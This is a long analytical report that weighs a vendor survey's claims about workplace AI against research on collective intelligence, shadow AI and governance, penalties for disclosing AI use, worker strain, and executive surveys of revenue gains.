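The best support for Bradd's claim is *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), in which Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including two of the 2010 authors, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they found strong evidence for collective intelligence, and how a group worked together was about twice as important in predicting it as its members' individual skill. Social perceptiveness also predicted collective intelligence.

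Another meta-analysis from the same year, *g versus c* (Rowe and colleagues, 2021), reviewed 19 samples covering 1,359 groups and checked who had collected the data. Woolley and affiliated researchers reproduced the general factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. *High-performing teams* (2024) reported no significant link between collective intelligence and either turn-taking or social perceptiveness.

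The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* and describe research that found Woolley's general factor only in tasks with a single correct answer. Planning a product launch has no single correct answer. They also point out that the eye test partly measures vocabulary, and that most people score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

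Bradd therefore presents a disputed finding as settled. Even if the finding is correct, it supports the worry about AI only if AI makes colleagues take turns less equally or understand each other less well, which these studies did not test.

### The missing test of fragmentation

No study here isolates fragmented tools as the cause of the gap between individual and organizational productivity. The experiments with workers varied whether people had AI or whether they had a human partner, but not whether their tools shared information. The clinic simulation came close to varying that, but it used AI agents instead of employees.

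The nearest comparison among real workers comes from the Copilot trial, where each firm could buy only 300 licenses and the median worker had one close colleague with access. If joint work were held back because people used AI without their colleagues, workers whose colleagues also had Copilot should have benefited more. Dillon and colleagues split the sample by the share of close colleagues with a license. Regular users in the half with the higher share finished joint documents about 32% sooner, compared with 12% in the other half.

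The difference is in the direction Miro would predict, but it could be due to chance, and meeting time did not clearly change in either half. Even in the better-equipped half, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. Colleagues with the same assistant can also still use it in private, without sharing the work.

The same trial suggests another possible cause. Workers with a Copilot license used it in 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm people worked for predicted their use much better than their industry or how many of their colleagues had licenses. All the firms had the same product, so the difference may have come from training or from how managers treated the tool, and a shared workspace would not change either.

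## AI use that managers cannot see or govern

Miro's second explanation for the gap is weak AI governance. A company may well gain less from AI when its managers don't know who uses it or for what, but there is little direct evidence that this lowers output. Making AI use visible can also backfire. In one experiment, workers relied on AI less and did worse work when an evaluator could see how often they followed its advice.

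### How weak governance could hold a company back

Suppose one of an insurance company's 50 claims handlers works out how to draft customer letters with a chatbot and saves two hours a week. If the handler tells nobody, the company saves only those two hours, rather than the 100 a week it would save if all 50 used the method and it worked equally well for each of them.

Many of the letters concern injuries, so the best drafts would use medical records. Unless the company provides a tool that is safe for those records, the handler has to write the hardest letters without AI or paste private information into a public chatbot.

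Mistakes are also harder to trace. If the chatbot keeps getting a deadline wrong, a supervisor who doesn't know that AI drafted the letters may treat each error as a separate mistake. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologized for several AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

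Managers who can't see how people use AI will also struggle to decide what to pay for. The insurer might buy 50 licenses for a tool that hardly anyone uses, while the company's most useful AI work happens on one handler's free account.

Strict rules can also reduce output. If the insurer takes six months to approve a safe tool, the 50 handlers lose 2,600 hours of savings, worth $130,000 at $50 an hour. According to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026), legal and compliance teams primarily lead AI governance. They may not give that loss much weight, because they have to answer for a leak but probably not for hours that claims handlers could have saved.

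Good governance can be the right choice even if it reduces output for a while. If a leak would cost the insurer $5 million, the six-month review pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a leak by 2.6 percentage points.

The compliance and security concerns that 58% of Miro's respondents reported are about risk rather than lost output. If all 50 handlers secretly used a banned chatbot and finished their letters in half the time, the insurer would be more productive but would also have a serious compliance problem.

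### Unapproved tools and the damage they cause

Security researchers call AI use outside an employer's rules "shadow AI". The broadest figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Some employers allow free tools, so the 70% does not measure rule-breaking.

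When the same survey asked more direct questions, the figures were lower but still high. 44% had used AI in ways that broke company policy, and 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. The 48% includes 14% who had done so only rarely. More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Surveys from 2026 give higher numbers, but companies with something to sell paid for them. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, says that 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two thirds of office workers in a survey for the software company PagerDuty admitted secretly using banned tools.

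The career website Resume Now found that 76% of 1,020 employees used AI tools they had found themselves. This was not necessarily against the rules, and many of them had no company tool to use instead. Human Resources Director reports that 52% of the same employees had an employer that supplied no AI tools or only free public ones.

Managers can also lose track of AI inside software they have approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of the risks to critical infrastructure, lists both personal accounts and AI features embedded in business platforms as making AI use harder to see and audit.

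In the best-known leak, Samsung employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and the company banned generative AI tools in 2023. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) also summarizes IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one in five organizations had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Their staff may also have ignored other security rules, so shadow AI may not explain the whole difference.

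An extra $670,000 would hurt a company of 100 people who earn $80,000 on average, since it is about 8% of a year's wages. At a company of 10,000 with the same average pay, it is less than 0.1%, far too little to cancel out a 2% saving in working time. Leaks are a good reason to govern AI, but they are unlikely to explain why individual gains don't show up in the results of most large companies.

### Whether bans stop unapproved use

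The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that breaches such as uploading sensitive information were most common where employers had the strictest rules. The share of employees who committed such breaches was 67% where the organization had banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use, and 33% where there was no policy.

Bans probably didn't cause all of this difference. Employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, which lowers the figure for organizations without one. An organization may also impose a ban, as Samsung did, because its staff have already leaked something, or because it holds unusually sensitive data. Still, the 67% is strong evidence that many people ignore bans.

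Interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals suggest why some employees hide their AI use. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some participants whose companies prohibited generative AI admitted using it secretly. They did not want to give up a productivity gain that their disability made especially important. One participant, to whom other employees sometimes reported, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use as long as it seemed responsible and improved their work. In such cases, employees still benefit individually from AI, but the ban makes it risky to share their methods.

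Bans keep some people away from AI altogether. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of those, or about 4% of all employees, gave a lack of approval as a reason. Far more non-users, 58%, said they didn't use AI because it was not helpful, required or used in their work.

### Why people keep their AI use private

Employers may still be able to see the private sessions that 69% of Miro's respondents described. A company can log every prompt that employees type into its own AI tool, even if their colleagues never see the prompts. People also write a lot of first drafts alone, with or without AI.

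But many people do hide their AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of employees who used AI had done so in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own work. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an earlier survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

One reason employees hide their AI use is that they expect others to think less of them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested this fear in four experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary tool for making dashboards. Those in the AI group expected colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

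The second experiment suggested that they were right to worry. Participants read about employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. In a hiring exercise, people who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it every day, but frequent users preferred such a candidate. The final experiment found that the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, as Reif and colleagues expected.

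These participants judged strangers from short descriptions. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows much more about them, so the penalty may be smaller in a real team. Reif and colleagues (2024) nevertheless suggest in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that the penalty could discourage employees from sharing their best methods. That would undermine Bradd's advice that team members share their prompts.

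In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The penalty may be larger for social tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people objected much less to using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than for social ones. Using AI to write a colleague a thank-you message would probably do more damage than using it to fix a bug.

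Disclosing AI use can also make others trust a person less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested the effect of disclosure by people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. Disclosure consistently reduced trust across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A summary of the research by the software vendor Datbot reports that investors had 18% less trust in an advertiser who disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in a graphic designer who did.

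Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. Hiding AI use therefore risks a larger loss of trust than disclosing it. Suppose someone would lose 18 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. Keeping quiet loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60% (18/30), and the chance is probably far lower than that for a paragraph typed into a chatbot at home.

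#### The incentive to hide saved time

Workers also have a reason to hide how much time AI saves them. A claims handler who tells a manager about the two free hours may get two more hours of claims to process for the same pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Employers raise their targets when they learn that people can do more, so people try to hide how much they can do. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, management raised the target and told engineers to use AI to double their output.

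Sharing the method could also lead to somebody losing their job. If all 50 handlers used it, the insurer would free 100 hours a week, which is the working time of two and a half people.

Hidden time savings would produce the pattern Miro describes even if the company's tools were perfectly connected. The handler could truthfully report working faster while the insurer sent the same number of letters as before. It is hard to find out how common this is, because people who hide spare time from their employer may not want to admit it in a work survey either.

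### When evaluators can see who uses AI

Miro's proposed remedy, a shared workspace, would make AI use more visible to colleagues and managers. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how visibility affects the work by hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort images into categories. They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the rate, based on ratings from a human resources specialist.

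For a random group of workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For another group, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the ratings were supposed to depend only on how accurate a worker would be if invited back to do the same task with AI.

| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible |
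|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They followed fewer of the AI's recommendations without getting better at choosing which ones to follow, and they made more mistakes.

Almog also assured the specialist that all the workers had strong records on the platform, and told a third group of workers about this assurance. That group still cut back on AI. When workers could choose which of their qualities to highlight in public feedback, disclosing their AI use more than doubled the share who chose confidence in their own judgment. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

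The fear had some basis. Almog invited some workers back to rate one another, and their pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. They marked a colleague down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. All the raters had just done the same job with AI, so experience with AI does not always remove the penalty, although Reif's hiring exercise might suggest that it does.

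But the workers who cut back probably hurt their own chances. They got 2.7 fewer answers right for every 4.3 recommendations they declined to follow, so following three more would have gained them about 1.9 correct answers. If the specialist judged as the other workers did, the penalty for following those three would have been only slightly larger than the penalty for one wrong answer.

A half-hour job for a stranger differs greatly from office work, and the effect in an office could go in either direction. Almog expects it to be larger in most workplaces, where people are less certain how their bosses judge them. But visibility might encourage AI use at a company that rewards it.

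The penalty may also fade as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to coworkers' AI-assisted performance, argues that knowing who uses AI becomes less informative once AI use is standard practice, and that colleagues also respond to what the AI-assisted work achieves. But Schilke and Reimann say in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the loss of trust will shrink over time.

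### Whether better governance raises output

Some survey results link employer support to better outcomes. In the Melbourne survey, 76% of employees with AI training said that AI had increased efficiency, compared with 56% of those without it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports a similar gap for revenue-generating activity, at 55% with training and 34% without. These figures reflect employees' own impressions, and training is only one way a company might govern AI.

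The training may not have caused the difference either. Trained employees may have jobs that suit AI better, or may have signed up because they already found AI useful. Companies that train their staff may also be better managed, and good management could lead to both clear AI rules and higher gains, even if the rules had no effect on the gains.

Suppose 60% of well-managed companies gain from AI and 20% of poorly managed ones do, whatever their rules. If 80 of 100 well-managed companies have clear AI rules but only 20 of 100 poorly managed ones do, the numbers that gain are:

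| | Well managed | Poorly managed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear AI rules | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| No clear rules | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

In a survey of these companies, those with clear rules would be almost twice as likely to gain, even though the rules had no effect. Microsoft found that workplace factors predict AI's reported impact better than individual factors, and this result could arise in the same way.

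A company could learn more from a staggered trial, like the one for testing a shared workspace, in which some departments get an approved tool and clear rules before others. It would need to test monitoring separately, because Almog's results suggest that a safe tool could raise output while being watched could lower it.

Companies that oversee AI well can still struggle to turn individual gains into company-wide ones. The software company in He and colleagues' study had records of each developer's AI use and spending, yet work piled up in code review. In the Copilot trial, employers supplied the tool, but meetings took as long as before. Weak governance may make this problem worse at other companies, but it was not the obvious obstacle at these.

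## How AI use affects strain and wellbeing

AI probably makes work more tiring for some people, particularly those who supervise a lot of its output. But no study here shows that it has made workers in general more stressed or unhappy, and people in several experiments enjoyed their work more with AI. Miro attributes the strain its respondents described to fragmented tools and people using AI alone. A year earlier, it also found a lot of strain, which it attributed to routine work and outdated software.

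### What workers noticed and what they feared

Some of Miro's respondents had already noticed more context switching, more AI output to review and more loneliness. Respondents also feared blurred roles, merged roles and a weaker culture of collaboration.

Bradd told Laguilles that 44% say AI has made their culture less collaborative. This may present the last of these fears as a fact, since the same share worldwide worried about a decline. Miro's releases do not give the wording of the question, but another regional result makes Bradd's version doubtful. Only "more than one in 10" respondents in Australia and New Zealand named collaboration as something AI had made worse, so it would be odd if 44% of the same respondents thought their culture had become less collaborative because of AI.

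Bradd may have been quoting a separate question. Bradd said 31% felt disconnected from colleagues, which doesn't match the 22% in the region who said AI made work feel lonely, so Miro evidently asked more questions than it has published. Without the questionnaire, it is safer to say that 44% were worried about their culture.

Roles may already be blurring. Atlassian's *New research reveals how AI is making jobs bigger* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which 92% of knowledge workers said their responsibilities had outgrown their original job description in the past year. People who didn't use AI were seven times as likely as the heaviest users to say their role had not changed. The heaviest users were also nearly twice as likely to take on work from other teams.

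However, AI can't explain most of that 92%. If 14% of non-users and 2% of the heaviest users said their role was unchanged, non-users would be seven times as likely to say so, but 86% of them would still have seen their jobs grow.

### Saved time that fills up with work

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, give the most detailed account of how AI can add to a workload. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person US technology company where employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye watched people work, attended meetings and held more than 40 interviews across departments.

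In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three changes that employees often made without being asked. They took on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which used up natural breaks in the day. They kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background.

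Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which people produce more because they can, managers come to expect the higher output, and the extra effort becomes normal. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that these employees revealed their spare capacity by using it.

Workers talked about momentum and new abilities when they described prompting and experimenting with AI, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey could therefore find both high satisfaction with AI and rising strain among the same people.

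The study shows how work can expand, but not how common this is or how much of the expansion AI caused. A 200-person technology company may be an unusually intense workplace, and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison. Ye and Ranganathan describe the research as still in progress.

In the randomized Copilot trial, by contrast, Dillon and colleagues found that workers who used the assistant spent less time working outside regular hours. Apart from the time saved, they detected no change in the amount or mix of people's tasks. Both studies may be right, because they cover different tools and workplaces. Copilot in 2023 and 2024 mostly helped with emails, meetings and documents, while some of the employees Ye observed ran several AI agents at once.

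The effect of AI on working hours may also depend on seniority. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses that AI has shortened the day. Bosses can often go home when they finish early, while employees may have to start another task.

Extra work is also hard to reconcile with Miro's headline claim that individual productivity gains do not reach the whole organization. If the sales analyst who finishes the monthly report by lunch spends the afternoon on a second useful report, the company gets more output for the same pay, even if the analyst is more tired. Extra work can strain employees without improving the company's results only if that work is worth little or gets stuck at a later step.

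### Constant checking of AI output

Supervising AI can be tiring even when the total amount of work stays the same. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for BCG. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI more than a person can cope with. Among the AI users, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

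The kind of AI work mattered. Someone who reads and interprets text from a language model has to oversee AI much more closely than someone whose agent completes administrative tasks. Fortune (2026) gives the differences associated with a high level of oversight:

| Measure | Difference with high oversight |
|---|---|
| Mental effort at work | 14% more |
| Mental fatigue | 12% more |
| Information overload | 19% more |

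Bedard and colleagues also found that people who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. An employee could therefore benefit from giving expense forms to AI and still be worn out by checking the reports it writes.

These are differences between people at one point in time. Jobs that need close oversight, such as checking contracts, were probably demanding before AI. Julie Bedard told Axios that the team had seen the problem in people known as high performers, who may have had heavier workloads than their colleagues anyway. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* says that overseeing too many AI tools "triggers" exhaustion, which is a stronger claim than a single survey can support.

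The 14% is also hard to interpret. Respondents reported whether they had *ever* felt this way, so the figure counts someone who felt exhausted for one afternoon along with someone who feels exhausted every day. They also had to identify AI as the cause, and a worker with several deadlines and several AI tools might reasonably blame either.

### Interruptions

An AI agent can interrupt the person who supervises it whenever it finishes a task or needs an answer. If each agent works for ten minutes between interruptions, four agents will interrupt their supervisor 24 times an hour, or once every two and a half minutes on average.

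An experiment from before generative AI suggests how interruptions might affect people at work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 students answered emails in an office simulation, with or without interruptions. The interrupted students finished faster and did the work just as well, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. They seem to have hurried to make up for the lost time.

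That would help explain how Miro's respondents could feel both more productive and more strained. But the students did one short task, and the interruptions came by phone or instant message. A person can also ignore an AI agent for an hour more easily than a ringing phone.

Context switching was already a common complaint before Miro asked how AI affects it. In Miro (2025), 59% of workers agreed that silos caused too much of it, which is close to Miro's current explanation. An AI tool that searches five applications at once could reduce switching between them, while running several agents increases switching between agents. Miro's 2026 figure doesn't separate these two kinds of switching.

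Ye proposes some remedies that don't require new software. Teams could batch non-urgent updates, set aside time for uninterrupted work, and pause to hear a counterargument before a major decision. Nobody has tested whether these habits reduce strain from AI. A shared workspace might reduce strain if it replaced several separate tools, but it would add to it if everyone received notifications about everyone else's agents.

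### Less contact with colleagues

The main evidence that working with AI makes people lonely comes from *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023), which reports four studies in different countries. The first followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company for three weeks. The more often engineers worked with AI, the lonelier they felt and the more they needed contact with other people. Family members reported more insomnia and after-work drinking among the frequent users.

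In the second study, the researchers told half of 126 property consultants in Indonesia to use AI as much as possible for three days, and the other half not to use it. The results were similar, except that AI use was not linked to drinking. Studies of 214 working adults in the United States and 294 employees of a Malaysian technology company produced similar results.

The second study is the most informative because the researchers controlled who used AI. But three days is short, and consultants who suddenly lose a familiar tool may turn to colleagues for help they wouldn't normally need. The research also began before conversational AI was common in offices. Talking to a chatbot may feel less isolating than using an older system that only gives recommendations, or may be a more tempting substitute for human company.

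Tang and colleagues also found that frequent AI users were more likely to help their coworkers, apparently because they wanted more contact. This suggests that some people respond to isolation by strengthening the connections between colleagues that Bradd worries are weakening. People who were anxious about their relationships reacted more strongly in both ways, so the effects probably vary a lot from person to person.

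It is unclear whether AI reduces contact between colleagues. Hale (2026), in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, describes workers asking AI questions they would once have asked a colleague. But Human Resources Director's *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (2026) reports on a global survey in which AI expanded workloads while making work more collaborative. Dillon and colleagues found no fall in meetings or email replies. Someone who asks AI how to format a spreadsheet may have more time to talk to colleagues about what the figures mean.

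### The strain that was already there

Miro surveyed workers in Australia, Japan, the United States and several European countries in June and July 2025 for its *2025 Momentum at Work Report*. Of those surveyed, 68% said that work caused them emotional overload at least once a month, and one in five said they felt it every day.

Miro linked the overload to maintenance work, its term for routine activities such as meetings, email and paperwork. Workers spent three hours on these for every hour of creative or strategic work. In the report, 52% found maintenance work stressful and 62% felt drained by the buildup of tasks.

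Respondents mostly blamed outdated tools (58%) and unclear or misaligned expectations (54%) for the growth of unrewarding work. Another 39% blamed inadequate use of AI, and 55% thought AI would reduce the burden of reporting. Miro thus presented AI mainly as relief from strain in 2025, but in 2026 it presented individual use of AI as a source of strain. Both claims could be true, but the remedy in both years was close to what Miro sells.

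The 68% figure can't show whether AI has since made things worse. Miro's 2026 release has no figure for emotional overload, and many of the 2025 respondents probably used AI already. Even a comparable 2026 figure wouldn't settle the question, because layoffs, inflation or a different mix of respondents could also raise it.

A better test would follow the same people for a year and compare those who started using AI with those who didn't. Suppose these shares reported overload at least monthly:

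| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI | 72% | 78% | +6 points |
| Did not use AI | 62% | 67% | +5 points |

AI added one point of overload, assuming that AI users and people without AI would otherwise have changed by the same amount. AI users were 11 points more overloaded at the end, but they had also been more overloaded at the start, and overload rose in both groups.

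In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) compared workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI as it spread through German companies. They used data from 2000 to 2020 from a German survey that interviews the same people every year. They found no significant harm to mental health or satisfaction with life and work. Physical health improved slightly, mainly among workers with less education.

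Workers in an occupation exposed to AI do not necessarily use it. If AI harmed its users' wellbeing but only one in ten people in an exposed occupation used it, the occupation's average would barely change. The results did show small negative effects on life and job satisfaction when exposure was based on workers' own reports. The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence about drafting with chatbots or supervising agents. The study is good evidence that earlier workplace AI did not cause widespread distress in Germany, where workers have strong legal protections.

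### Experiments in which people felt better

Newer experiments cover generative AI, though mostly for a few hours at a time. In Noy and Zhang's writing trial, people who could use ChatGPT reported higher job satisfaction. At Procter & Gamble, employees who worked with AI for a day reported more excitement and enthusiasm, and less anxiety and frustration, than those without it. Those working alone with AI were at least as positive as people working in pairs without it.

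Both experiments gave people a tool that suited the task, and neither required them to check a colleague's AI output. The participants may also have enjoyed the novelty. According to Ye, people can feel excited in the moment and still become exhausted over several months, and a one-day trial would detect only the excitement.

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond lasted much longer and covered people's ordinary jobs. After support workers received an AI assistant, customers treated them more politely and asked for a manager less often. Angry customers are a large part of why support work is exhausting, so the assistant may have directly reduced some of the strain. The workers still handled one conversation after another in a familiar system, which is very different from supervising several AI agents.

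### Errors and resignations

Strain could reduce a company's output if tired people make more mistakes or leave. Ye told Counts that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgment and increase errors, but Ye's study did not count errors. In the BCG survey, people with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue and were more likely to make mistakes, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026). Both findings are based on questionnaire answers, and nobody checked the respondents' work.

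Bedard and colleagues cited a 2018 Gartner estimate, which Fortune also reports, that poor decisions cost a company with $5 billion in revenue $150 million a year. That is 3% of revenue, but it covers all poor decisions and predates generative AI. If 14% of the people making decisions have brain fry and their poor decisions cost a third more as a result, the additional cost would be about $7 million, or 0.14% of revenue. This calculation assumes that a third more fatigue raises the cost of poor decisions by a third, which the survey did not test.

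The figures on quitting are somewhat firmer. Fortune reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it. At most about 208 respondents can have reported brain fry, so assuming random sampling, the true difference could be from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

For a company with 1,000 AI users who earn $80,000 each, the cost might work out as follows:

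- 140 of them have experienced brain fry.
- 48 of the 140 intend to leave, instead of the 35 one would expect without brain fry.
- If a third of the additional 13 actually resign and each costs $40,000 to replace, the company loses about $170,000.
- That is 0.2% of its $80 million wage bill.

This loss is small compared with the 5.5% of the week that AI users say they save. It would be larger if the people who left were the company's best AI users, which Bedard's remark about high performers suggests is possible. It would be zero if exhaustion and leaving were linked only because people who already wanted to leave were more likely to report exhaustion.

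The 2023 version of the customer-support study looked at actual departures and reported that agents with the AI assistant were less likely to quit, especially new agents. The firm did not assign the assistant at random, so agents who were likely to stay anyway may have received it first.

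## What companies see in output and revenue

Most executives say AI has not yet changed how much their company sells per employee. The most careful surveys put the average gain so far at under 1%, although the same executives expect larger gains in the next few years. Companies that redesign their work around AI report better results than those that don't. That fits the advice of Miro's chief executive, but well-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their work and to do well.

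### How output can rise without revenue

Imagine an agency whose employees each write 100 market reports a year and sell them for $2,000 apiece. With AI, each employee can write 110. The effect on revenue per employee depends on what customers and competitors do:

| What happens next | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|
| Customers buy all the extra reports at the old price | $220,000 |
| Customers want no more reports, and the agency keeps all its staff | $200,000 |
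| Customers want no more reports, and the agency cuts its staff by 9% | $220,000 |
| Competitors use AI too, and the price falls by 10% | $198,000 |

In the third case, revenue per employee rises by 10% even though the agency sells no more than before. In the last case it falls by 1%, although customers get more reports for less money. National productivity statistics correct for price changes, so they would show the last case as a gain.

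None of these outcomes depends on whether the agency's tools share data. Miro's explanation concerns gains lost between colleagues, but a company can also lose them after the work reaches the market.

### What executives in four countries report

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks.

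| | Companies using AI | Executives who saw no effect on sales per employee in three years | Average gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

The 89% includes companies that don't use AI at all. If every executive who saw an effect works at one of the 69% of companies that use AI, still only about 16% of those companies (11/69) have seen one.

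The answer categories were coarse. Executives could report no effect, a change of up to 5% or a change of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gives an average gain of 0.29% over three years. An executive whose company had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no effect". If the 89% who reported no effect had each gained 1% without noticing, the true average would be about 1.2%.

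Even that would be less than the time American workers say they save, which Bick and colleagues have estimated at 1.4% to 2.2% of all working hours since late 2024. American executives put the gain in sales per employee at less than 0.3%. Either most of the saved time had not turned into sales, or workers overestimated how much they saved.

The Australian result is hard to reconcile with Miro's. Only a quarter of Miro's respondents in the region saw no company-wide gain in productivity, while 79% of Australian executives saw no effect on sales per employee. Miro ran its survey about ten months later, and "productivity" is a looser term than sales per employee. Miro's respondents also probably included more AI enthusiasts. But the difference is so large that at least one of the surveys must be a poor guide to what Australian companies have gained.

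### Why it matters who answers

The executives' survey deserves more trust on this question, partly because of how the researchers recruited respondents. The American and British panel members are unpaid, and recruiters first telephoned them to confirm their position and company. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also verify the American members' identities.

Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostor shares as high as 80%. The share can get this high even if few people lie, when the real group is small. Suppose a paid panel has 100,000 members, of whom 200 are chief financial officers. If just 1% of the other members claim the job to qualify, 998 impostors join the 200 real officers and make up 83% of the sample.

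The problem is much smaller for a survey of ordinary office workers, because most people who say they are office workers are telling the truth. In Miro's survey, the warning therefore applies mainly to answers from leaders and enterprise decision-makers, such as the two thirds who planned to introduce an AI workhub. Miro has not said whether it checked their jobs.

Over about ten years, the sales and employment growth reported by American and British members of the central bank panels has tracked national output and employment. Their forecasts of their own companies' growth have also tracked actual growth a year later.

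Executives are not necessarily good at judging what AI did, because company accounts don't separate its effect from that of a price increase or a new product. The executives in this survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many had little direct experience with it.

### Revenue growth minus employment growth

A second survey asked about AI's effects in enough detail to calculate the productivity gain. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025, most of them chief financial officers. Each executive estimated how much AI had changed the company's revenue and its number of employees. The researchers then used the rule

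growth in revenue per employee ≈ growth in revenue − growth in employment

Large companies expected AI to raise revenue by about 1.8% in 2026 and cut employment by 0.7%. If a company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue saw those changes, it would take in $20.36 million with the equivalent of 99.3 employees. Its revenue per employee would rise 2.5%, from $200,000 to about $205,000.

The executives also estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly. These perceived gains were larger than the calculated ones:

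| Change due to AI | Under 500 employees, 2025 | 500 or more employees, 2025 | Under 500 employees, expected 2026 | 500 or more employees, expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Revenue per employee (calculated) | +0.55% | +1.05% | +1.74% | +2.53% |
| Output per worker (perceived) | +1.67% | +2.10% | +2.97% | +3.06% |

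Baslandze and colleagues put the calculated gain across all companies at 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026. Their 2026 figures by company size are slightly lower than those in the table, presumably because some executives answered only one of the two questions.

For 2025, the perceived gain was about three times the calculated gain at smaller companies and twice at larger ones. Individual executives' answers therefore show a gap similar to the one Miro describes. The executives believed workers were producing more, but most of that increase did not show up in revenue.

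Baslandze and colleagues think the gains missing from revenue are probably delayed. Workers may complete tasks faster while still spending much of their time on experiments and learning, and better quality can take a while to bring in customers. But executives may also overestimate output per worker, much as METR's developers overestimated their own speed. And if competition has pushed prices down, as in the agency example, some of the gain has gone to customers and won't show up in the company's revenue later.

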